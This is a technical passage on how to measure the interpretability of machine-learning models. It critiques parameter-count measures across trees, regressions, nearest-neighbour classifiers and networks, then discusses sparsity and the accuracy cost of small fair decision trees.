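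*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) limits path length instead of just measuring it. Each prediction can use at most four tests, but each test can have up to four outcomes instead of two. On 21 datasets, the resulting trees averaged 2.95 tests per prediction and 20.6 leaves. CART trees with the same limit averaged 3.42 tests but only half as many leaves (10.3). The contrast was greatest on a dataset of telescope readings, where the new trees had shorter paths but averaged 77 leaves, compared with about 15 for CART. The new trees were also slightly more accurate overall.

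Park and colleagues chose path length as their main measure because people usually interpret predictions one at a time. They also report the number of leaves, and caution that neither number alone shows that people can interpret a tree. Their paths are short partly because a single test can use several thresholds. For example, sorting applicants into four income bands takes three thresholds, but path length counts it as one step.

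## What counts as one parameter, and whether counts compare across model classes

Even among trees, the same decision can take different numbers of nodes. Park and colleagues' trees allow multi-way tests, so sorting applicants into four income bands takes five nodes, one test and four leaves. An ordinary tree with two-way tests needs seven nodes to sort the applicants the same way. Across model classes, decision complexity counts different things: nodes in a tree, coefficients in a regression, stored cases in a nearest-neighbour classifier or support vector machine, and connections in a neural network. It then places all the totals on one scale.

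Jo and colleagues do not define "parameter", and the definition can change how models rank. If a parameter is a number that training adjusts, a k-nearest-neighbours classifier has none, because training only stores the data. Its decision complexity would be zero, making it the simplest model. Counting each stored case as one parameter avoids this absurd result, but a case contains several numbers. In the COMPAS dataset, each case has six feature values and a label. The classifier needs all seven, six to measure distance and one to vote.

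### A recount by stored numbers

One way to compare the models more fairly is to count every number that a trained model must store to make a prediction. Each test in a tree then counts as two, one for the feature it checks and one for the threshold, and each leaf counts as one. A stored case counts as one for each feature plus one for its label, and a support vector as one for each feature plus one for its signed weight. The intercept of a regression and the biases of a network also count. Jo and colleagues allow for "a possible bias term" in their rule for regressions but leave it out of their published figures.

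A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, so it stores 7 × 2 + 8 = 22 numbers. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores 4,629 × 7 = 32,403. The support vector machine stores 3,255 × 7 = 22,785, plus one bias.

| Model (COMPAS) | Published count | Stored numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Full tree, depth 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
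| Full tree, depth 3 | 15 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Neural network | 700 | 801 | 1.1 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 779 | 1,168 | 1.5 |
| Support vector machine (RBF) | 3,255 | 22,786 | 7.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 32,403 | 7.0 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 88,639 | 1.5 |

The recount leaves the order of the nine models unchanged on COMPAS and Adult. On German, where each case has 20 features, the network moves from eighth place to sixth. It stores 2,201 numbers, compared with 9,535 for the support vector machine and 15,750 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, both of which had lower published counts than the network. Logistic regression, with 21 numbers, also moves ahead of the depth-3 tree, with 22. The tree's 22 numbers include thresholds, but FairOCT's basic formulation needs none because it assumes that every feature is a yes-or-no question. Without thresholds, the tree stores 15 numbers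 and stays ahead of logistic regression.

The ranking is fairly stable because the gaps are wide. The published counts for COMPAS run from 3 to nearly 60,000, and the recount multiplies none of them by more than about seven. The sizes of the gaps are much less stable. On COMPAS, the forest's published count is almost 13 times the nearest-neighbour classifier's, but the forest stores less than three times as many numbers. On Adult, the ratio falls from 12 to 1.4. We can reasonably conclude from these counts that a forest is far larger than a regression, but not how many times as complex it is as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

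### Rankings that clash with the ratings

Decision complexity ranks the neural network as more interpretable than the CART tree on COMPAS (700 against 779) and on Adult (1,300 against 5,101). The tree has the lower count only on German (329 against 2,100). But Jo and colleagues rate the tree higher on every dataset, giving it "Medium" simulatability and a global scope, compared with "Low" and "None" for the network.

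The model with the better simulatability rating has the higher count in five pairs of models on COMPAS, four on Adult and one on German. In all three datasets, for example, the support vector machine has a lower count than the nearest-neighbour classifier but a worse rating. Counting stored numbers doesn't help, since it raises the number of such pairs on German from one to three.

Some of these results depend on settings the researchers chose. On COMPAS, each hidden unit adds seven connections to the network, six from the features and one to the output. A network with 111 hidden units would have 777 connections, and one with 112 would have 784. Adding 12 units to Jo and colleagues' network would have given it more connections than the CART tree has parameters, although a reader would hardly notice the extra units. Researchers can also adjust the size of a tree. Billa and colleagues limited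 their ordinary decision trees to a depth of 6 because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes and are hard to interpret. A binary tree of depth 6 has at most 127 nodes, far fewer than the network's 700 connections.

One response to the clash is that the parameter count has failed to measure interpretability. A reader can understand a test such as "more than one late payment?" by itself, and one path through the CART tree has only about ten nodes. A single weight in the network means little without the others, so a scale that counts a node and a connection equally will make networks look simpler than they are.

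The opposite response is that the ratings are wrong. Lipton argued that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network, and Jo and colleagues' ratings may just reflect each class's reputation. A count is useful partly because it can contradict that reputation. The lender's network has eight connections and is surely easier to take in as a whole than a tree with 779 nodes.

Lipton's point is sound, but it doesn't justify the count here, and the ratings are more believable than the counts. A network with 100 hidden units is not compact, and nobody could work through 700 multiplications and 100 nonlinear functions by hand in reasonable time. Neither model is readable as a whole, but a person can still follow one case through the tree.

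### What "minimum" could mean

The definition of decision complexity does not specify what the minimum is taken over. It could be taken over the parts of the trained model as written, so that the count excludes only parts the model never uses, or over every model that makes the same predictions as the trained model on every possible input.

Jo and colleagues' rules are not consistent on this. For a support vector machine with a linear kernel, they count the features and not the support vectors. Such a machine compares two cases by multiplying their matching features and adding the results. Suppose the lender's machine used a linear kernel but kept the same four past applicants, each with a weight of 1. Its score for a new applicant would be:

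(5 × income + 3 × debt + 1 × late payments) − (4 × income + 4 × debt + 2 × late payments) + (3 × income + 3 × debt + 2 × late payments) − (2 × income + 6 × debt + 4 × late payments) + bias

This simplifies to 2 × income − 4 × debt − 3 × late payments + bias, which has three coefficients and no longer includes the past applicants. The same algebra reduces any number of stored cases to one coefficient per feature, and Jo and colleagues count the parameters in this shorter version. The RBF kernel can't be simplified this way because each comparison passes through an exponential function before the machine adds the results.

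For trees, decision complexity counts the parameters of the model as written, even though a smaller tree may make the same predictions. Suppose the lender judges applicants with late payments by their debt and all other applicants by their income. A tree that tests for late payments first needs one more test on each side, so it has three tests and four leaves, for a decision complexity of 7. A tree that tests debt first can make the same decision for every applicant, but it must then test for late payments on both sides, and test income for anyone without them. It has five tests and six leaves, for a decision complexity of 11.

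McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent and measured how common they are. For each of four datasets, they listed every tree of depth 3 or less that scored within 0.02 of the best one. The score was the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf. They then removed trees with trivial splits, which are final tests that lead to the same prediction either way, and counted how many different functions the remaining trees computed. The figures are averages over five subsets of each dataset.

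| Dataset | All near-best trees | Without trivial splits | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

About 69% of the COMPAS trees contained a trivial split, so they had at least two more nodes than they needed. These trees qualified because the margin of 0.02 allows two surplus leaves. The best tree can't contain a trivial split, because removing the split would reduce its penalty. FairOCT maximises the number of correct predictions, and its penalty on size is optional, so by default it can keep a split that changes nothing.

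Equivalent trees can also differ in their per-prediction counts even when they are the same size. McTavish and colleagues describe a model that predicts "yes" only when two conditions both hold. A tree can test either condition first, and both versions have five nodes. For a case that meets the first condition but fails the second, the tree that starts with the first condition needs two tests, while the tree that starts with the second needs only one. If the value of the first condition is missing for that case, the first tree can't make a prediction, but the second still predicts "no".

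McTavish and colleagues rewrite each tree as a list of sufficient conditions to remove the effect of the order of tests. The lender's rule becomes "repay if the applicant has late payments and low debt, or has no late payments and high income". This has four conditions, however large the original tree was. The decision complexity of the 11-node tree is therefore 11 if we count the tree as written, 7 if we minimize over equivalent trees, or 4 if we minimize over equivalent lists of conditions.

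Finding the shortest list can be very slow, so decision complexity would no longer be quick to calculate. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, built a family of trees that are especially hard to shorten and ran the software that McTavish and colleagues had used on them. The software took less than a second for a tree of 21 nodes and about 46 minutes for one of 39. They stopped it after nearly 42 hours on a tree of 45 nodes. Real trees may be much easier, and McTavish and colleagues expect the method to be fast for trees with few leaves. But Jo and colleagues' CART trees had hundreds or thousands of nodes.

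Checking whether two given trees are equivalent is far easier. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compare each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different prediction. If some input could follow both paths, the trees disagree on that input. If no pair of paths shares an input, the trees are equivalent. For trees of 1,203 nodes, the check took 3.7 seconds. They also point out that there can be more than one shortest list of conditions, which matters when comparing two lists but not when counting conditions, because all the shortest lists have the same length.

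A model in one class can also have an exact equivalent in another. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) start with a random forest or similar ensemble and search for the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction for every possible input. The forest's thresholds divide the inputs into boxes. No threshold passes through a box, so the forest's vote is the same everywhere inside it. The algorithm then finds the smallest tree that separates boxes with different votes, reusing its solutions for smaller regions. Six features with nine thresholds each produce a million boxes. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but Vidal and colleagues found optimal trees for many practical datasets.

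The single tree may be smaller or larger than the forest. If the lender's forest consisted of three copies of the same five-node tree, it would have 15 nodes, while one copy would make the same predictions with 5. Suppose instead that the three trees each make a single test, one on income, one on debt and one on late payments, and the majority decides. This forest has 9 nodes, but the smallest equivalent tree has 11. It stops after two tests if they agree and otherwise makes the third. Its depth is 3, the sum of the depths of the three small trees. Vidal and colleagues prove that the smallest-depth equivalent tree is never deeper than this sum.

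If the minimum ranged over all equivalent models of every class, a forest and its single-tree version would have the same decision complexity. The measure would then depend only on the function a model computes, not on the model a person has to read, so it could not detect whether replacing a forest with an equivalent tree made the model easier to follow. For a measure of interpretability, it is therefore better to count the parameters of the model as written. A needlessly large tree then scores worse than a smaller one with identical predictions, but it is also harder to read. Researchers could still remove trivial splits and unused parts before counting, since this is quick and does not change the kind of model.

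### Rewriting models in a common language

Another way to handle the changing units is to translate all the models into one language before measuring them. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies, which are models that choose an action in a game or control task. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate large neural networks that already performed well. The smaller models were linear models, ordinary trees, neural networks with up to 16 units per layer, and "oblique" trees, whose tests use weighted sums of several features. Repeating this across tasks and settings produced roughly 40,000 policies.

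They then "unfolded" the policies into plain Python programs that spell out each calculation in order, with no hidden matrix operations. In one example, a linear policy drives an underpowered car up a hill. The program calculates one score for each of three actions from the car's position and velocity, and picks the action with the highest score. The score for the first action is:

0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

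The program contains nine fitted numbers, three for each action. Jo and colleagues score a linear model by counting its features, which would give only two here. Their rule works for two classes, where one set of coefficients is enough, but it does not reflect how the model grows with the number of classes.

Kohler and colleagues measured the time each program needs to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working through one decision, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. Size in bytes is close to the recount by stored numbers, since every number adds a few characters, but it also includes the arithmetic and comparisons around the numbers.

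When measured as the original software objects, policies of the same class got almost the same results even if one had many more parameters than another. After unfolding, larger policies scored as less interpretable. Trees did better than neural networks on time, because a tree uses only one path per decision. On size, networks could do better than trees with a similar number of parameters. The best balance of performance and interpretability came from a neural network for landing a spacecraft and from a tree for the video game Pong.

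These results support either side of the dispute about the CART tree and the network, depending on whether a person wants to follow one decision or read the whole model, which suggests that no single number can settle it. Kohler and colleagues regard the results as validating their method, because the times match earlier research that found trees easier to understand than models with equations, and the sizes match Lipton's point about compact networks. This agreement is fairly weak support for the method, because when two measures disagree, one of them is likely to match whichever view turns out to be right.

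Running time also hides the difference between easy and hard steps, because a processor multiplies by 30.830 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers. Program size depends partly on how many decimal places the programmer prints. Kohler and colleagues also note that a program with loops, once unfolded, can change in length from one decision to the next. They faced the problem of different units when they measured how long it takes to prove that a policy will never choose a certain action in a given range of situations. They did this only for neural networks, because trees require different software and the times would not have been comparable.

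### Declining to compare

Billa and colleagues avoid these difficulties by comparing interpretability only within a model class. They see no direct way to compare k-nearest neighbours, for example, with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data.

Their counts, which treat regression coefficients smaller than a millionth as zero, are still useful for comparing models within a class. Lasso, a form of regression that pushes coefficients towards zero, produced shorter equations than ordinary linear regression without a significant loss of accuracy. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree, produced much smaller trees than the standard method. Its predictions were only slightly worse, but training took about 100 times as long. Both methods produce ordinary trees, so their node counts can be compared directly.

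Even within a model class, one parameter can be harder to interpret than another. Billa and colleagues also tested a regression that includes squares and products of features, such as income multiplied by debt. It had more terms than the other regressions, and they point out that the terms themselves are also harder to interpret. In an ordinary regression, a reader can tell what one more late payment does to the score. If late payments also appear in a product with debt, the effect depends on the level of debt, and the number of terms does not reflect this.

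Their approach can't help a lender choose between a regression and a tree. Billa and colleagues compare their 16 methods mainly by predictive performance and training time, and leave readers to judge which kind of model they would find easier to understand. Jo and colleagues had to make that judgment themselves, because the price of interpretability has no meaning unless one model is more interpretable than the other. They mainly compare trees of at most 15 nodes with models that have hundreds or thousands of parameters. The choice of unit hardly matters for gaps that wide, but it matters a great deal for closer comparisons, such as 6 against 7 or 700 against 779.

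## Sparsity and simple model classes

Sparsity has a separate definition for each model class.

The sparsity of a linear or logistic regression is measured by the number of nonzero coefficients, excluding the intercept. Textbooks write this number as ‖β‖₀, where β₁ to β_F are the coefficients of the F features.

For a decision tree, sparsity usually means the number of leaves, though some researchers use the depth. Trees of the same depth can differ greatly in size. With two-way tests, a tree of depth d has between d + 1 and 2^d leaves, so a tree of depth 5 can have from 6 to 32.

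Researchers measure the size of a rule list by counting either its rules or the conditions in all its rules. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* reports that counting conditions is typical. This is also safer, because a list of two rules may contain twenty conditions.

Jo and colleagues give no counting rule for rule lists. Rewriting the list as a tree would allow a count, but it can make the model look much bigger. Suppose the lender approves applicants with a high income and low debt, and also those with no late payments and a steady job. As a list, this takes two rules with two conditions each and a default for everyone else, for a total of four conditions and three predictions. The smallest tree that makes the same decisions has six tests and seven leaves, because an applicant can fail the first rule on income or on debt, and the tree has to repeat the second rule in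 both places.

### Few parameters or few features

A model with few parameters doesn't necessarily use few features, and vice versa. Leblanc calls a predictor "sparse" if few of its parameters are non-zero and "parsimonious" if it keeps only a few features.

The average CART tree for COMPAS is parsimonious but not sparse, since it tests at most six features but has 779 nodes. In an ordinary regression the two properties coincide, because each feature has one coefficient. They differ when a feature appears more than once. Rudin and colleagues show a screening score for sleep apnoea with five coefficients but only four underlying features, because body mass index appears with two thresholds.

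A model can have low decision complexity and still use many features. A nearest-neighbour classifier with ten stored cases scores 10 under the published rule, even if each case has 500 measurements.

For a lender, the number of features determines how long the application form is and how many entries someone has to check. The number of parameters has more to do with the calculation that follows. An applicant may not care about either number, since a single decision can depend on fewer features than the model uses.

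### A regression with fifteen zeros

The German credit dataset has 20 features, so a logistic regression computes this score:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₀x₂₀

Suppose the lender trains the model with the lasso, which sets 15 of the 20 coefficients to zero. Those 15 terms are zero for every applicant, so a loan officer could cross them out and get the same prediction from the remaining five coefficients and the intercept.

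This model has a sparsity of 5. By definition, its decision complexity is the minimum number of parameters needed to make a prediction, which is also 5, or 6 with the intercept. But Jo and colleagues say that a regression's decision complexity is "always equal to the number of features in the data", which is 20 here.

The choice changes how the regression ranks against small trees. A score of 5 makes it simpler than a full tree of depth 2, which has 7 nodes, while a score of 20 makes it more complex than a full tree of depth 3, which has 15. The published rule also makes the score depend on features the model ignores. If the lender added 100 irrelevant features and the lasso gave them all zero coefficients, the score would rise from 20 to 120 without any change in the calculation. In contrast, features that a tree never tests add nothing to its node count.

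The definition is therefore a better guide than the rule, which can be fixed by counting only the non-zero coefficients. The published figures of 6, 12 and 20 would probably stay the same, because Jo and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings. These penalise the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them but hardly ever makes them exactly zero.

### Penalties and caps

A training algorithm can keep a model sparse by charging for size or by limiting it:

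Penalty: minimise error(f) + λ × size(f)

Cap: minimise error(f), subject to size(f) ≤ k

Here f is the model, size(f) is a count such as the number of leaves, and the user chooses λ or k. Rudin and colleagues include both a penalty and a constraint in their general formula for interpretable machine learning, and some methods use both.

The penalty λ sets how much a new leaf must reduce training error to be worth adding. At 0.01 per leaf, it must correct more than 1% of the predictions on the training data. For COMPAS, that means at least 47 defendants, whereas Jo and colleagues let CART create a leaf for as few as three.

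The two methods can select different models. Suppose the lender knows the best possible tree of each size, and trees with more than six leaves do no better than those with six. The last two columns give the percentage of wrong predictions plus the penalty.

| Leaves | Wrong predictions | Total at 1 point per leaf | Total at 2.5 points per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 24 | 27 |
| 3 | 18% | 21 | 25.5 |
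| 4 | 17% | 21 | 27 |
| 5 | 14% | 19 | 26.5 |
| 6 | 13.8% | 19.8 | 28.8 |

A penalty of 1 point per leaf selects the five-leaf tree, and a penalty of 2.5 points selects the three-leaf tree. No penalty value selects the four-leaf tree, because the three-leaf tree has a lower total above 2 points per leaf and the five-leaf tree has a lower total below 2 points. A lender who has decided that a loan officer can handle at most four leaves therefore needs to cap the number of leaves instead of penalizing each one.

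A cap has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize leaves within the limit. With a limit of six leaves, the lender's tree would include the sixth leaf even though it corrects only 0.2% of predictions.

A penalty on leaves also indirectly limits the size of the best tree. With two classes, a tree with a single leaf predicts the more common class and is wrong at most half the time, so at a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, its error rate plus penalty is at most 0.51. A tree with more than 51 leaves would have a penalty above 0.51 even if it made no errors, so the best tree has at most 51 leaves, or 101 nodes, however much data the lender collects.

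Penalising the number of non-zero coefficients in a regression can make training slow. With 20 features, there are 2^20, or about a million, sets of features to choose from. The lasso avoids this search by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, |β₁| + … + |β_F|, which still drives many of them to zero. But Rudin and colleagues caution that it also distorts the remaining coefficients. In the simplest case, a linear regression on uncorrelated features with a common scale, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.3, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients that removed the smaller one would leave the larger one at 0.9.

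### Small trees, scores and lists

Such limits produce, among other models, optimal trees of limited depth. FairOCT, by Jo and colleagues, starts with the layout of a full tree of the chosen depth. Each position above the bottom row can test one feature, predict a class, or stay empty because an earlier prediction ended the branch. A solver then searches over all the combinations for the best tree, whereas CART never revisits a split.

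Searching over whole trees can save many nodes. Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf tree built split by split with an optimal 9-leaf tree for the same problem. Their decision complexities are 31 and 17. The drawback is computing time. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, the solver did not reach a guaranteed optimum at depth 3 within the limit of three hours per run.

A scoring system is a linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers, so that a person can add up the points on paper. Training an ordinary regression and rounding its coefficients can ruin the model. For example, coefficients of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 round to 1, 0 and 0, which removes two of the three features. Rudin and colleagues instead recommend searching directly for the best whole numbers, with a penalty for each nonzero coefficient.

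Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, used this approach for a common screening test for dementia and related conditions. The person being tested draws a clock showing ten past eleven from memory, then copies a printed clock showing the same time. A digital pen records each stroke. The researchers had 453 tests from patients with memory disorders, vascular cognitive disorders or Parkinson's disease, and 406 from healthy people. One of their models predicts a memory disorder if the total is below 10:

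| Clock | What the drawing shows | Points |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | All digits present, none repeated, in the right order | +5 |
| From memory | Hour hand present | +5 |
| From memory | Digits other than 12, 3, 6 and 9 in the correct eighth of the clock | +1 |
| From memory | Crossed-out digits | −3 |
| From memory | Two hands not present | −1 |
| From memory | More than 60 seconds to draw | −1 |
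| From memory | Minute hand points to the 10 | −6 |
| Copied | Digits other than 12, 3, 6 and 9 in the correct eighth of the clock | +4 |
| Copied | Repeated numbers | −3 |

A pair of clock drawings with no mistakes scores 15. The minute hand should point to the 2 at ten past eleven, and someone whose only mistake is pointing it to the 10 scores 9. The model flags that person for a possible memory disorder.

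Clinicians' existing scoring systems had 8 to 15 rules on average, so Souillard-Mandar and colleagues capped their models at ten features and added a penalty for each feature used. They added a second penalty for features that are harder to understand. For example, the total time for both clocks carries a higher penalty than the time for one clock, because working out the total requires knowing both times, whereas a plain count of features would treat the two the same. The resulting score was more accurate than the clinicians' existing systems, but less accurate than models without these limits.

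The clock score has a decision complexity of 9 under the definition. The published rule for regressions would instead count every feature available in training, including those left out of the score. Neither count depends on whether the coefficients are whole numbers. Nine coefficients with four decimal places would give the same results, although they would be harder to add up during a two-minute test.

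Short rule lists, such as the lender's two rules with a final "default", are another simple class. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* describes falling rule lists, which order the rules by the probability of some outcome, highest first. A doctor could read one from the top to find the patients at highest risk.

### Why trees can outgrow regressions

An ordinary regression on F features has at most F coefficients, however many cases it trains on. A tree can test the same feature repeatedly with different thresholds until every training case has its own leaf. On the 4,629 COMPAS training cases, a regression has at most 6 coefficients, while a tree could have up to 9,257 nodes if no two cases were alike.

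Jo and colleagues raise this difference as an objection to comparing sparsity across model classes, citing the 2022 version of the survey by Rudin and colleagues.

The objection explains why trees and regressions often have very different counts, but it doesn't show that comparing two particular models is a mistake. A tree with 779 nodes is large whether or not it could have been larger. If the objection ruled out such comparisons, it would also rule them out for decision complexity. Under the published rules, a regression has a decision complexity of F and a tree with L leaves has a decision complexity of 2L − 1, so the regression's count has the same limit as before and the tree's can grow just as freely. A penalty or cap in training also removes much of the difference, as the limit of 101 nodes shows.

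A more serious difficulty is that a decision rule can be short in one model class and long in another. Suppose a loan applicant must meet at least five of nine yes-or-no criteria. A scoring system can express this rule with nine coefficients of 1 and a threshold. A decision tree needs at least 252 leaves, or 503 nodes, however the tests are chosen, because it has a separate path for each sequence of answers that settles the decision.

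Trees have the advantage for other rules. The lender in the previous section judged applicants with late payments by their debt and everyone else by their income, which takes a tree of seven nodes. If the three features are yes-or-no answers, no regression on them can make the same decisions without extra terms, such as the product of late payments and debt.

A high count may therefore mean only that the lender chose an unsuitable model class. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* calls it very subjective whether a tree or an equivalent set of rules is more complex.

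### When a small tree is enough

Whether a small tree can replace a complex model depends on the model's decisions and on the tests the tree may use. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) worked out how closely trees built from a given class of simple tests, such as comparing one feature with a threshold, can approximate a target, such as the decisions of a neural network. A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a random case, which depends on how common each kind of case is. They measure the tree's complexity by its depth.

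Their main theorem requires the class of tests to have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of points that the tests can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, that number is three. Under this condition, exactly one of the following is true:

1. For some mix of cases, no tree gets closer to the target than a certain error.
2. Trees can get as close as anyone likes for every mix of cases, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
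3. Some fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every mix of cases.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate this with a disc in a plane, where the target is "yes" inside the disc and "no" outside. If the tests only compare the horizontal coordinate with a threshold, a tree can't separate a point inside the disc from a point directly above it that lies outside, so some error always remains. A tree whose tests can use any straight line can approximate the disc as closely as desired, but it needs more lines for cases closer to the edge, and the number it needs has no upper limit.

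A fixed depth is enough if there is a gap around the disc where no cases occur. A polygon drawn inside the gap then separates the two classes perfectly. For a disc of radius 1 and a gap of 0.1, a regular octagon fits. A tree that checks its eight sides one after another has 17 nodes. For a gap of 0.01, the polygon needs 23 sides and the tree 47 nodes.

Bressan and colleagues prove that there are no targets for which the depth has to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. Suppose that, for any mix of cases, some tree of depth d does slightly better than guessing. For any finite set of cases, a theorem from game theory then guarantees a weighted collection of such trees in which a clear majority is right about every case. A fixed number of trees drawn from this collection is enough to keep the majority right. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then the third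 to every leaf of the result, and so on, gives one large tree that records all the votes. Its depth is at most d times the number of trees, and neither d nor the number of trees depends on the required accuracy. The result extends beyond finite sets because a large enough sample of cases can stand in for the whole population.

If no such depth d exists, each depth has a hard mix of cases. Any proposed formula for the depth fails on the single mix that combines them.

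For classes of tests with infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth need not grow faster than log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. They don't know whether a fixed depth would be enough for these classes too.

Even when the depth is fixed, the tree may have to change as the required accuracy increases. Suppose the target is the line x + y = √2 and the tests are lines with rational coefficients. A single test can approximate the target as closely as desired, but each improvement in accuracy may need a different line.

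The theorem also holds for other measures of size, which Bressan and colleagues call graded complexity measures. Such a measure, Γ, gives a number to every decision rule that someone can build from the simple tests with "and", "or" and "not":

- Γ(f) = 0 if f is a single test.
- Γ(not f) ≤ 1 + Γ(f).
- Γ(f and g) ≤ 1 + Γ(f) + Γ(g), and the same for "f or g".

The number of "and", "or" and "not" operations in the shortest formula for a rule meets these conditions, but the number of nodes in the smallest tree does not, even after subtracting the 3 nodes of a one-test tree so that single tests score zero. The lender's rule about income and debt and its rule about late payments and jobs each need a tree with 5 nodes, 2 more than a single test. Joining them with "or" should therefore need at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 more nodes than a single test, or 8 in total, but the smallest tree has 13.

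A fixed depth still limits decision complexity, since a tree of depth κ has at most 2^(κ+1) − 1 nodes, but the limit can be far too high to be useful. With 20 yes-or-no features, a tree of depth 20 can reproduce any target exactly by testing every feature, but a full tree of that depth has 2,097,151 nodes. Bressan and colleagues also leave open how much data and computing time it would take to find a small tree where one exists.

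## What keeping the count low costs in accuracy

A lender that uses a small tree may misclassify applicants whom a larger model would classify correctly. Jo and colleagues introduced decision complexity for an experiment that measured this loss, called the price of interpretability. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) had already used that phrase in discussing the same trade-off for linear models.

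### How FairOCT finds a tree

FairOCT uses mixed-integer optimisation, which looks for the best values of a set of variables when some of them must be whole numbers. Here the variables are yes-or-no choices, written as 1 or 0. Some record which feature each node tests, some record which class each leaf predicts, and the rest record each training case's path from the top of the tree to the node where it gets a prediction. Constraints send a case left if its value for the tested feature is "no" and right if it is "yes".

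Let z(i, n, k) be 1 if case i stops at node n and receives class k, and 0 otherwise. If yᵢ is the true class of case i, the objective is:

maximise Σᵢ Σₙ z(i, n, yᵢ)

This sum is the number of training cases that the tree classifies correctly.

A fairness constraint rules out trees that treat groups too differently. Under statistical parity, the same share of each group should receive the positive prediction, such as "repay". For groups A and B, with N_A and N_B members in the training data, the constraint is:

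−δ ≤ (1/N_A) Σ_(i in A) Σₙ z(i, n, 1) − (1/N_B) Σ_(i in B) Σₙ z(i, n, 1) ≤ δ

The user chooses δ, the largest disparity allowed. Suppose the lender has 60 past applicants over 25 and 40 younger ones. A tree that approves 45 of the older group and 20 of the younger has approval rates of 75% and 50%, a disparity of 0.25. If δ is 0.10, the solver must reject this tree however accurate it is. It could accept a tree that approves 42 and 24, because the rates would be 70% and 60%, a disparity of 0.10.

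The solver can discard whole groups of trees at once by proving that none of them beats the best tree found so far. When nothing is left to check, that tree is optimal for the training data. But the number of candidates grows very quickly with depth. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 80 ways to fill in a full tree of depth 1, 128,000 for depth 2 and about 330 billion for depth 3. The average running times, in minutes, reflect this:

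| FairOCT tree | COMPAS | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Depth 2 | 50 | 140 | 111 |
| Depth 3 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The last row reflects the three-hour limit and not the time needed to finish.

### The experiment

The protected groups were defendants of different races in COMPAS, women and men in Adult, and people aged 25 or under and people over 25 in German. Jo and colleagues trained FairOCT with 55 values of δ, from 0.01 to 0.55, on each of the five random splits. Besides statistical parity, they tested constraints on error rates, such as equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group.

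They compared FairOCT with five other methods, two of which also produce fair trees. RegOCT searches for an optimal tree but penalises disparity instead of capping it. DADT grows a tree one split at a time and can then change the predictions of some leaves until the disparity is low enough.

The other three methods work with almost any class of model. Correlation Remover alters the data before training so that the features are less correlated with group membership. Exponentiated-gradient reduction tries different weights on the fairness constraints during training. The Randomized Threshold Optimizer adjusts the predictions of a finished model. Jo and colleagues applied each method to CART trees, logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks.

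At a fixed level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases than FairOCT. On German, a random forest trained with Correlation Remover beat the depth-2 tree by about 6 points, or 15 more correct predictions in a test set of 250 people. On COMPAS, a neural network trained the same way beat it by about 3 points, or about 46 more correct predictions in a test set of 1,543 defendants.

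Part of the accuracy lost by using a small tree depends on how the algorithm builds the tree. In a separate comparison at depths 2 and 3, which used DADT's definition of disparity, FairOCT was more accurate than three versions of DADT by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points on average. A lender could therefore gain accuracy by using FairOCT instead of DADT, without making the tree deeper.

### What the 4.2 points measure

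The average price of interpretability covers only the levels of disparity that both kinds of model reached. On COMPAS, the neural network had no results with a disparity below 0.15, while FairOCT found trees with almost none. A court that required a disparity below 0.05 could not choose that network, so its 3-point advantage in accuracy would be irrelevant. The fairness requirement can also affect accuracy more than the size of the model does. FairOCT's accuracy on COMPAS ranged from 55% to 68% as its disparity ranged from 0 to 0.25, and that 13-point spread is about three times the average price of interpretability.

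The forest and the network used Correlation Remover, while the small tree was trained with a cap on disparity. Some of the gap may therefore come from the fairness method rather than the size of the model.

Several features of the experiment probably make the loss of accuracy look larger than it is. Nearly all the depth-3 runs hit the time limit, which Jo and colleagues give as the main reason trees of all three depths performed similarly. A better search might have found more accurate trees with 15 nodes. On Adult, FairOCT had 2,700 training cases, about 12% of the number available to the complex models, though its accuracy was still comparable to theirs. And if the best complex model is the one with the highest test accuracy, it will sometimes rank first by luck.

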